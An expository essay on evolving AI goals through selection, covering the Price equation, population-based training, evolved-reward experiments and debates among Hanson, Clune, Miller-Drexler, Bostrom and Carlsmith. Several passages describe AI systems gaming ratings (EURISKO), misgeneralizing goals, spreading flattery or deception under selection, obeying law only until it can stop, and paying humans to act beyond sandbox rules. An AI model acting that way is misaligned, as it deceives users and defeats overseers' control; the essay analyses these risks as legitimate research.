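# Letting selection, rather than designers, set the goals of AI systems

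## What does it mean to let selection settle an AI's goals?

An AI system's goal is whatever its behaviour works to bring about, such as winning a game or keeping a user in conversation. Developers usually try to set that goal themselves. They write a formula that scores behaviour, or collect human ratings of answers, and train the system until it scores well. A smaller line of research uses selection instead. Researchers make many systems that differ from one another and pass on their traits when copied, let them spread or vanish according to how they perform, and see what goals the survivors have.

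Animals are the precedent for goals set by selection. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the engineer supplies the rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that biologists instead trace an animal's motivation to evolution over many generations. No one wrote a reward formula for animals, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers that evolution must have given organisms their preferences. Whether something similar could work for machines depends on what does the selecting and what gets copied, which the theory of selection alone does not specify.

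### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction), and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will evolve. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

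The conditions on the list are minimal. Inheritance can work through any mechanism, including genes and culture, and one variant can out-reproduce another for any reason. Lewontin did not even require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Fitness, in this sense, is only the number of copies or successors a variant leaves.

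One of his examples is a test-tube experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues, who let RNA molecules copy themselves using an enzyme. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When the mixture contained a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. A variant's fitness thus depends on its environment, so whoever chooses what goes in the tube strongly influences what evolves there.

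Lewontin wrote that any entities in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and his logic doesn't exclude software. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list what an AI agent could pass on: prompts, memories, tools, code, policies (rules for choosing actions) and adapters (small add-ons to a trained model). Variation can come from rewriting or fine-tuning these, or from merging models. Agents can reproduce at different rates depending on benchmark scores, user engagement or sales.

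### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us when a population will change. An equation by George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, describes how much. In words: the change in the average value of a trait, from one generation to the next, equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, plus the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form (subscripts left out):

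ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, Δz is the difference between the parent and its offspring, and E means the average over all parents. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of this one, so it always averages 1. The new average of the trait is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because E(w) = 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z. Gardner calls this covariance the selection term and E(w Δz) the transmission term.

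Suppose a population is split evenly between two variants of a system, one with some trait (z = 1) and one without it (z = 0). Their fitnesses (w) are 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1. Then E(wz) is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and the covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If every copy is faithful, the transmission term is zero, and the trait's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one generation.

If copying is imperfect and one in ten offspring of the first variant loses the trait, the transmission term becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the share rises only to 0.54. If one in six lost it, the share would not change, although selection would favour the trait as strongly as before.

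Some theorists consider the Price equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner grants that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing without further assumptions, but he replies that someone learning football needs to know that the side with more goals wins. For AI, the useful part is the covariance, which shows that a trait is associated with being copied but not why. If users keep the assistants that please them, a disposition to help and a disposition to flatter would both spread, to the extent that each covaries with being kept. A trait that was associated with fitness during selection, but is not the same thing as fitness, is a proxy, and the equation has no term that distinguishes the two. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for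 self-designing AIs*, rederives the equation while developing a model of AI systems that design their own successors.

### Criterion, reward and goal

The phrase "selected to want" conflates three things that can differ. The fitness criterion is the rule, set by people or by circumstances, that determines which variants get copied. The reward function is the formula that scores an agent's behaviour while the agent learns. The goal is what the agent's behaviour ends up working towards.

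A small experiment shows how a selection criterion can differ from the reward that best serves it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put a learning agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every time step in which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, so it had to keep going back for water. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the agent's lifetime fitness under each. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one also penalised thirst. Using the fitness criterion itself as the reward would therefore have produced a less fit agent, because an agent with a limited lifetime does better when the reward hints at the value of water than when it has to discover that value for itself.

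A video game experiment shows that an agent's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent went competently to the wrong place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses the same case and stresses that the reward was correct, because the agent earned it if and only if it took the coin. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" led to the same behaviour, and the agent learned the second goal.

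In an evolved learner, selection may produce a reward function that differs from the fitness criterion, and learning may then produce a goal that differs from the reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. Even with such a reward function, the agent may learn a different goal. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several kinds of motivation that could be equally fit under the same selection. One system might seek to be selected, another might seek something it would gain by being selected, and a third might have several unrelated motives that together produce the same behaviour. If that is right, knowing the fitness criterion narrows the range of possible goals but doesn't show which one a system has.

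### Three processes that could do the selecting

Population-based training is the most controlled of the three and the closest to everyday engineering. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) trains many networks in parallel, each with its own weights (the numbers it learns) and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). After a fixed stretch of learning, the procedure compares a network's score with the rest of the population. A network that lags behind copies the weights and settings of a better one, and the procedure alters the settings slightly at random before learning resumes. Weights and settings therefore vary and get copied, and engineers pick the score that determines which ones are copied.

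When people fix the objective and selection only finds ways to meet it, the process is ordinary evolutionary search. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues scored machine translation networks with BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The networks had no influence, even indirectly, on whether good translation was the goal.

A year later, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) extended much the same method to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in which each side tries to steal the other's flag. A win or loss after five minutes gives an agent little information about which of its thousands of actions helped. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent's reward was its own weighting of those points. Agents learned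 from their own rewards, and mutated copies of better agents replaced weaker ones. People still chose winning as the criterion for selection, but selection now determined what each agent was rewarded for along the way. This is the first sense in which one can select goals rather than solutions.

Open-ended evolution, which has no fixed end point and keeps producing new kinds of behaviour, removes the score as well. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) shows how selection can run without a judge, using a simulated flat world of round agents that hunt for food. Each agent inherits a reward function from its single parent, with random changes, and spends its life learning to collect as much of that reward as it can. Eating raises its energy and moving lowers it. Well-fed agents are more likely to have offspring, and hungry or old ones are more likely to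 die. The reward function is what varies and gets copied, and nobody ranks the agents or picks the parents. The world is far from open-ended in the strict sense, since its reward functions have only two adjustable weights in the basic version, one for food and one for exertion.

In market selection, firms, investors or products that earn more grow, and those that earn less disappear. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) describes product lines as lineages that improve by small changes from one version to the next, with some flourishing and others dying out. Designs and business practices vary, and successful ones get copied into the next version and into more installations. Boudry holds that consumers ultimately choose which products succeed, but also counts designers, programmers and regulators among the sources of selection on AI. Each of these groups has its own reasons, and no single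 person wrote the resulting selection criterion.

Copying is also less exact in a market than in a simulation. A company may train a successor model largely from scratch and keep only the name, the data and the staff. Boudry follows Godfrey-Smith in treating natural selection as a matter of degree, and counts the rise and fall of empires as a marginal case because empires don't reproduce. Some AI product lines are probably closer to that marginal case than to a clear one such as bacteria.

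### Breeder and ecosystem settings

These processes can also be classified by who controls them. In a breeder setting, people set the fitness criterion and control which systems get copied. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls the copying. The terms come from a 2026 paper on evolvable AI by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose abstract appears in The Living Library.

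Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) likens the pair to domestication and blind evolution, and the comparison provides a test. In biology, Boudry notes, an animal counts as domesticated when humans decide which individuals breed. By this test, dogs are mostly domesticated and house cats only partly, since many cats roam and choose their own mates. Dogs, cats and wolves all meet Lewontin's conditions, so we can infer little from those conditions about what kind of creature will result.

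Population-based training clearly fits the breeder setting. Markets are more like the cat. Developers decide which models to build and release, but the public's choices determine which ones prosper, and once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter it. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation is an odd mixture, because no one chooses the parents, but the simulated world runs on a computer that the researchers can switch off. Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but doubt that regulators can apply it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

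Breeders have a limitation too, and Boudry's essay quotes Darwin on it: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make much the same point about AI. People will have to judge complex systems by their behavior in tests, which can easily miss a rare and catastrophic failure.

### What people still fix

Leaving goals to selection does not take people out of the process. It moves their decisions to the set-up.

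Designers build the environment, and in doing so they set the range of goals that can evolve. Kanagawa and Doya's basic reward function could respond only to food and exertion, so an agent might inherit a taste for moving about but could not inherit one for company.

Designers also write the copying rule. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), a recent simulation of competing cells, a cell may try to reproduce once it has 8 units of energy and an empty neighbouring square. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 if the target square has at most two genetically similar neighbours, and 0.5 otherwise. The parent loses as little as 1 unit, yet the newborn starts with 10. The designers deliberately chose not to conserve energy, so reproduction can create it, which is impossible in a physical environment. Changing these amounts could well favour different behaviour. Even *Embodied artificial evolution*,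 which imagines evolution among physical objects instead of simulated ones, describes human engineers as designing the rules of reproduction and selection.

A third way to influence selection is to control resources. Kanagawa and Doya capped the food supply (at 100 items in most runs), set how much energy agents used to stay alive and to move, and gave each child 40% of its parent's energy. When they supplied too much food, reward functions stopped evolving. Agents with good reward functions then had little reproductive advantage over agents with bad ones, so the covariance in Price's equation largely disappeared.

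Somebody also decides when to stop and what to keep. Population-based training ends by returning the highest-scoring network, but a run without a score has no such natural end. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* argues that evolving reward functions have no clear point on which to settle, because what benefits one agent depends on what the others are doing, and the others keep changing. The goals a researcher finds therefore depend partly on when they stop the run. In a market, nobody controls all of these choices, and nobody can stop the process and pick the winner.

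## Why would anyone leave an AI's goals to selection?

Few people have proposed leaving an AI's goals to selection. Miller and Drexler came closest in *Comparative Ecology* (1988), where they wanted programs to compete for paying users and the successful ones to copy themselves. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, recommended automated search as a route to intelligent machines, but listed the values it might produce among its dangers. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people could live alongside machines with almost any values, provided everyone kept to the same law, but he doesn't propose selecting AI goals. A few other writers welcome whatever competition produces. People often confuse these positions, although an argument for one may not support another.

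### Search has beaten hand design

Clune's case starts from the history of machine learning. Early researchers in computer vision tried to write the rules for seeing by hand, with poor results. Later researchers designed features by hand, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012, researchers had enough data and computing power to let the algorithm learn the whole system, which performed better. By 2019, an automated search had found the network design with the best results on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in learning algorithms too.

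Clune's proposal, an "AI-generating algorithm", has three parts. One searches for the structure of the network, another for the rule by which it learns, and the third generates the environments in which it learns. The outer search that produces the learners can be slow and wasteful as long as the learners themselves are quick and efficient, just as evolution was slow and wasteful but produced people, who learn quickly. Clune objects to the label "evolutionary" because the outer search could use other methods, such as following gradients (calculating which small changes improve the score). He thought this approach was more likely to produce general AI first than assembling the parts by hand, though he was highly uncertain.

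He also appeals to precedent: Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence once, so we know that the approach can work. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, cautions that observers only find themselves on planets where evolution produced observers. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, we would still look back on an unbroken record of success. The precedent shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not how often, and it is very little evidence of what a second run would produce, including whether the result would be friendly to people.

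Clune cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods able to exploit huge amounts of computing tend to win in the long run. Applying this to goals requires extending the argument. If programmers could not write down how to see, perhaps they can't write down what to value either, and should leave that to a general process too.

Extending this argument from methods to goals leaves a serious gap. In computer vision, researchers could count a system's mistakes by checking its answers against labelled photographs. People chose the goal and left only the method to the search. Nobody has a comparable way to score values, and developing one would mean solving much of the problem that selection was supposed to avoid.

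Clune's own scheme has the same gap. He says he does not know what the part that invents environments should be rewarded for. His most promising idea is to favour environments that are neither too easy nor too hard, and in which agents with experience elsewhere learn faster than beginners. Both conditions concern learning, so neither would favour a considerate agent over a ruthless one.

Clune himself raises many of the objections to this approach. He expects an AI produced this way to be less likely to share human values than one built piece by piece, because its makers would control and understand it less. Some of the set-ups most likely to succeed could also be the most dangerous. A researcher who imitated the brutal side of natural selection might get agents with human vices such as violence and deception, because those traits help an agent survive under such conditions. The researcher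 might even reward these traits without noticing. And if brutal competition were the fastest method, or people merely believed it was, somebody would have a motive to use it.

He also raises a concern about the agents' welfare. Evolution produced intelligence on Earth through an enormous amount of animal suffering, and a simulated version might repeat that if its agents could feel.

Clune recommends AI-generating algorithms despite the risks because he thinks technology has done more good than harm, society is better off knowing about the risks, and people will probably take the fastest path anyway. He also calls for safety research specific to the approach. These may be good reasons to study AI-generating algorithms, but they are not reasons to trust the goals that selection produces.

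Another version of the argument about general methods is a forecast that, in a crowded world of autonomous systems, the ones that copy themselves best will spread, whatever goals their makers wrote down. This forecast is a reason to worry about selection, and people who accept it may well want more control over AI goals.

### Law in place of shared values

Hanson wrote his 2009 post after a workshop at which most experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed something. If you had to move to another country, you would look for one where your skills were in demand, goods were cheap and nobody was likely to rob you. You probably wouldn't choose it by reading a survey of its inhabitants' values.

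Hanson applies this to robots in two stages. While their abilities are roughly comparable to ours, we should want them to be capable and law-abiding, so that they make good trading partners. Once they far surpass us, we will be more like retirees choosing where to live, with few skills to sell and a strong interest in having our property respected. He argues that humans could live comfortably on their investments if the robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves, and that it hardly matters what the robots want if they get it mainly through voluntary exchange.

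On this view, competition could push AI values in almost any direction without much harm. Hanson expects something like this. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he describes the most likely future as "lawful capitalism", in which the organisations that make AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose the values implicit in AI behaviour. He also expects AIs to multiply so easily that their wages stay close to subsistence. Since many people might then be unable to earn a living, he suggests insurance that pays out from a global portfolio of assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. Under this plan, people's livelihoods would depend heavily on property rights.

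Hanson relies on self-interest, rather than kindness, to keep powerful AIs from taking that property. He argues that people mostly obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that groups strong enough to rob others hold back because one seizure makes the next one easier, and they could be its victims. For example, working adults could kill all the retired and take their savings, but they don't.

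Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on control and AI, thinks Hanson assumes too much. Legal and social incentives might not bind AIs that held most of the hard power, because a threat of punishment works only if somebody can carry it out. The comparison with retirees is also weaker than it looks, because most workers have a stake in protecting retirees' property since they expect to grow old themselves, while AIs would not expect to become human. AIs could enforce strict property rights among themselves without extending them to humans.

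Powerful agents would not need to break the law either. Bostrom points out that they could influence governments to pass legislation in their favour. He adds that even perfect enforcement would cover only what somebody already owns, and most resources in space have no owner yet.

Hanson's defenders can reply that AIs may never act as a single side. One reader of Carlsmith's essay compared them to clever people, who could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because being clever gives them no common cause and conflicts over power divide people in other ways. Bostrom similarly argues that even in a general war over resources, alliances would shift, and some of the less efficient agents might strike a good bargain with the winning side. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay disagreed, arguing that unless many of the AIs were reliably on our side, a divided set of AIs could leave humans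 no better off than a united one.

Changing the law might strengthen the incentive to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would gain from peace. They would give AIs the right to make contracts and hold property. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi also argues for property rights, which he regards as a stable way for parties to coordinate. An AI that owns property has something to lose if the law breaks down. But this incentive weakens as one side grows strong enough to protect its own property and take everyone else's. Hanson's argument therefore seems less convincing as power becomes less widely spread, and humans would depend on it most in that later period.

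Relying on law still requires AIs to be willing to obey it, or at least to respond to its penalties, and selection would have to preserve that. A reader of Hanson's post asked why, if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we should avoid giving them other values. Hanson could answer that obedience is easier to check than a whole set of values, which seems right for ordinary cases but is less reassuring for an AI that obeys only until it can safely stop.

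### Markets use knowledge that no designer has

Miller and Drexler started from the practical problem that software was becoming too complicated for anyone to plan. Their companion paper, *Markets and Computation* (1988), proposes what they call agoric systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Processor time and memory would have owners, who would charge programs for using them. A program that provides a service would pass on its costs to its users and may add a royalty. It could succeed by selling its service for more than its inputs cost, even if it had no information about the system as a whole.

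The underlying argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people need, and of the cheapest way to supply it, is spread across millions of people. No planner can collect it all, but prices summarise enough of it for each person to make sensible local decisions. Miller and Drexler conclude that consumer choice could produce software that serves people better than anything its programmers could plan or even understand.

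In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler argue that human markets are clumsy at evolving good ideas. A profitable business method earns money for the company that uses it, but the method can't use that money to spread to more minds. In software, a successful program could keep its earnings, buy more processing power and copy itself with small changes. Miller and Drexler call this a direct market, because the program that earns the money is also what gets copied. They accept that it would resemble "social darwinism" more than human society does. They don't consider this cruel, because the participants are not people and going broke doesn't hurt them. Clune was much less sure that artificial agents would never feel anything.

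They didn't assume that competition would produce helpful programs under any rules. One of their examples is a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two programs that cooperated earned 3 points each, and two that cheated earned 1 each. A program that cheated a cooperative partner earned 5, and the partner earned 0. The winner was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous one. When Axelrod let programs multiply in proportion to their scores, cheats did well until trusting victims became scarce, and then TIT FOR TAT drove the cheats to extinction.

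Miller and Drexler suggest that the rules affect what selection favours. Animals can take food by force, so they evolve "teeth and armor". In a market that makes theft impossible, a program can get resources only by offering something in return, so selection should favour productive sellers and wary buyers. Miller and Drexler present this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

Miller and Drexler also drew a lesson from a failure in EURISKO, an early AI program written by Douglas Lenat. EURISKO was a collection of rules of thumb that modified and rated one another, and a rule's rating decided how much computing time it received. One rule reached the maximum rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated highly. In response, Lenat protected certain rules from change. Miller and Drexler preferred a currency that programs could pass around but not create. With such a currency,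 a group of rules that only rated one another highly would run out of money unless somebody outside kept paying. Eric Baum's Hayek machine later implemented a similar idea.

The money ultimately comes from human users, so people still set the fitness criterion through what they buy. Nobody has to write down the goals of the individual programs. Miller and Drexler expect those goals to differ, and the system as a whole would typically have no goals.

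Miller and Drexler list some of the strongest objections themselves, as unsolved problems. A simple rule can stop one program from reading another's memory but can't detect fraud, because that requires understanding what the seller promised. Monopolies are hard to recognise automatically, and markets undersupply public goods (benefits that people enjoy whether or not they pay). They describe the profit motive as a motive to do what people will pay for, but to cheat them when the seller's reputation won't suffer. They rely mainly on wary customers, helped by agencies that track reputations, to guard against this. That defence seems weaker when the seller is an AI that understands the product, and perhaps the customer, much better than the customer does.

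Another difficulty is that prices carry much more information about what buyers want and can afford than about harm to bystanders or the needs of people with no money. Prices may well provide more information about demand than any designer has and still be a poor guide to what an AI ought to pursue.

The security that the proposal depends on also has a limit. Inside the computer, a ban on theft can be made impossible to break. But Miller and Drexler want their markets to join the human economy, where programs could earn real money and even hire people. A program could then pay someone to act for it outside the computer, where the computer's rules don't apply.

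### Does winning show that a system deserves to win?

In the arguments covered so far, the winners of competition had to be useful to people, or at least tolerable to live alongside. A more radical position drops that condition and holds that if one kind of mind outcompetes another, it has earned its place. Views of this kind are most often linked with the philosopher Nick Land and with effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. They endorse the results of selection rather than offer a method for choosing an AI's goals.

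Bostrom doubts that many people would defend the argument in its bare form, but suspects that it persists as a vague deference to nature. If a plague killed every mammal, he replies, the germ would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good. Fitness is a measure of how many successors something leaves, so a claim about who ought to have successors also needs a moral premise, which biology does not supply.

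Bostrom then imagines that people could copy their minds into computers and buy mental skills as separate modules. A mind that bought a module for arithmetic, then one for language, then one to make its decisions might outcompete minds that did these things themselves. The eventual winners could be efficient assemblies of parts with no consciousness, in a society full of wealth and technology with no one to benefit from it.

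In his other scenario, the winners are conscious but do nothing except work. Digital minds could copy themselves almost at once, so their population could grow far faster than any economy, and average income would fall towards subsistence. Agents that spent time on friendship, music or games would then be at a disadvantage against those that only worked. Bostrom calls agents that keep such activities eudaemonic. He argues that their being outcompeted would be a disaster even if they survived, because their share of resources would shrink and most of the universe would go to purposes with little or no value.

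Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that play and art would survive selection as signals of a mind's qualities. Natural selection has produced extravagant displays such as the peacock's tail, which is a reliable sign of health because it is hard to grow. But minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could check their qualities directly, just as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Some signals are also wasteful, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

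He says we have no strong reason to expect better than these two scenarios, though he doesn't claim that either is likely. If competition does lead to either, he would use taxes, subsidies and other rules to make worthwhile lives competitive. He thinks this would require global coordination, because a country that adopted such rules alone would lose ground to rivals that didn't.

Hanson offers a subtler defence of the winners that doesn't equate success with merit. In a conversation Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. Human values have changed greatly over time, and as Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, Hanson attributes much of this change to competition and accident rather than careful reflection. The ancient Greeks might have been appalled by us, but we are glad they didn't fix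 our values in advance, so perhaps we should give our successors, including artificial ones, the same freedom.

Carlsmith answers that almost any being will be glad to have the values it has. If we accidentally filled the future with creatures devoted to causing suffering, they too would be grateful that nobody had interfered. The winners' approval is poor evidence that a change in values was good. He suggests asking instead whether the people who lived before the change would approve if they understood everything and thought it through. Aristotle defended slavery, but might have changed his mind after hearing the arguments against it. If new values took over only because they helped their holders spread, that gives us no reason to expect such approval.

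The remaining reply is that our own standards also came from evolution. If we prefer friendship to endless work just because that preference helped our ancestors reproduce, why should it count for anything? Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

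A debunking argument claims that natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was true. Some versions challenge all of morality, while others are narrower. De Lazari-Radek and Singer challenge self-interest but not impartial concern for everyone, and Jaquet challenges values that stem from bias towards our own species. The narrower versions could matter a good deal for AI, since Dale and Saad note that undermining our beliefs about the special moral status of humans would leave it unclear how the moral status of humans compares with that of AIs.

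These arguments are controversial, but even if one of them works, it doesn't support the goals that selection would produce. Learning where our values came from doesn't show that the opposite values are right. Selection among AIs would also be open to the same objection, because it would favour goals that lead to more copies, whether or not they were good. An engineer who has lost confidence in her own values has reason to hesitate before building them into a machine, as Dale and Saad argue, but she gains nothing by taking the machine's values from another process that doesn't select for moral truth.

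One theory of ethics comes closer to supporting the winners' goals. Dale and Saad describe how the philosopher Sharon Street, who defends a debunking argument, concludes that moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements, somewhat as the rules of etiquette do. If she is right, a different course of evolution would have produced different moral facts, and AIs with very different attitudes might be correct by their own standards when they replaced us. But they would still be wrong by our standards, and the theory gives us no reason to adopt theirs in advance.

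## What happens when evolution writes the reward function?

Researchers have evolved reward functions in simulations since the early 1990s. In most of these experiments, people chose the fitness criterion, and selection favored reward functions that helped a learning agent score well on it. Google DeepMind's Habitats, which appeared in November 2026, evolves goals without any overall task.

### Early experiments

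*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes one of the first attempts to let evolution write the reward function. Its simulated creatures learned during their lives, and each inherited its own way of evaluating what happened to it. A creature that inherited a liking for something harmful would learn to seek it out, and would probably leave few descendants. Selection could therefore act on the evaluations through the behaviour that creatures learned from them. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) surveys research that combined learning with artificial evolution. Some of the researchers wanted better performance, while others wanted to understand how the two processes affect each other.

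### The best reward for a limited learner

In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed a general definition of a good reward function, which also covers the earlier experiment with food and water. Take an agent with a fixed way of learning, a set of reward functions it could use, and a range of environments it might face. Let it live out its life in many of those environments under one reward function r, and measure the fitness F of each life history h. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

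r* = arg max E[F(h)]

One of the candidate reward functions is the fitness criterion itself, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than that. The experiments measured how much better than the fitness criterion it could do.

In the first experiment, an agent lived in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two randomly chosen corners. A closed box normally held food. After opening a box, the agent had one time step to eat before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box. In one version of the experiment, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life.

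The best reward function in that version gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on the boxes. It usually gave -0.05 for being hungry, but only -0.01 just after the agent had opened a box. Agents with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives opening boxes, as if in play, so they had already learned how by the time the food arrived. They also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes. Agents with the best reward based on eating alone mostly loitered beside one box and waited for it to close, which got them less food. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time but neglect to eat.

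The second experiment produced a much larger gap. An agent searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only on reaching it, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck because it planned as though worms would be where it had found them before. It ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the agent had not recently taken in the same place. With it, the agent ate about 409 worms. Novelty contributed nothing directly to the agent's fitness, but someone who read only the reward function might conclude that the agent's purpose was to seek it.

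Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for the agent's limitations, such as a short life or an inability to see the food. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by valuing only its number of descendants. If so, the reward that selection favours depends on the learner as well as the environment, and a reward that suited a weak learner might be poor for its more capable successor.

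In both experiments, the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on, then searched the possible rewards more or less exhaustively instead of evolving a population. The results therefore show which rewards selection would favour if it could find them, but not whether an evolutionary process would find them.

### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

Population-based training made it practical to evolve rewards for much larger networks. In the Capture the Flag experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, each agent had its own reward weights for thirteen kinds of event, such as picking up the opponents' flag or tagging an opponent (which sends that player back to base). The training procedure chose which agents to copy by estimating how often a team made up only of one agent would beat a team made up only of another. Each number a copy inherited had a 5% chance of changing by 20%,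 and the copy then played 1,000 games before its numbers could change again.

The designers had set the sign of every weight in advance, positive for events that help a team and negative for events that hurt it. A 20% change cannot flip a weight's sign, so selection could change how much each event mattered but could not, for example, make an agent value losing its own flag.

The weights shifted over the 450,000 games of training. Early on, agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base late in training. The most useful reward seems to have been different for beginners and experts, which would be hard for a designer to anticipate with one fixed set of weights.

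An agent that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. Agents trained on the game's own points system, with six points for capturing a flag and one for picking it up, improved but levelled off below strong human players. The full system played well above that level, and a pair of its agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. However, the full system also had a new network design, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved rewards. Two versions that differed only in their rewards provide a better comparison. In a test without opponents, agents trained on the game's points collected 14 flags per match, and those with evolved weights collected 23.

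Jaderberg and colleagues report that keeping the population diverse was difficult. They also call the method greedy, because it copies the agents that currently perform best and may discard a slower learner that would eventually have done better. Both problems could matter more when agents differ in their goals than when they differ in their learning rates, because a goal that dies out early may never reappear.

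### When evolved rewards produced cooperation

In Capture the Flag, what was good for an agent was also good for its team. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses two games in which individual and group interests conflict. In both, five players at a time collect apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near unpicked apples, so players who quickly pick them all destroy the orchard.

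An agent's reward was its own points plus an extra amount, which a small inherited network calculated from how well all five players had recently done. Agents could therefore evolve to be rewarded for the success of others, penalized for it or unaffected by it. Without this extra reward, a population of 50 agents ended up with a group total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest.

Giving each agent its own reward network made little difference when agents met at random. Groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, because the networks tended to evolve to reward selfish behavior. The training procedure copied the agents with the most points, and an agent rewarded for other players' success may earn fewer points because it spends its time cleaning while they pick apples.

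Two changes did produce cooperation. The first was to match cooperative agents with each other, which in Cleanup meant ranking them by how much cleaning they had recently done. Group scores became very high when the agents also had reward networks, but matching alone had no effect.

The other change was to evolve the reward networks as a separate population. In each game, all five players used the same reward network. That network's fitness was the group's total score, while the fitness of each player's policy was still that player's own score. This worked about as well as matching, even with random partners. It also performed as well as a reward that earlier researchers had designed by hand from the economics of fairness.

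The evolved rewards differed between the games. Wang and colleagues found that in Cleanup, it was apparently enough to reward agents when other players got rewards. The network for Harvest was more complicated, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also needed a way to stop each other from picking too much.

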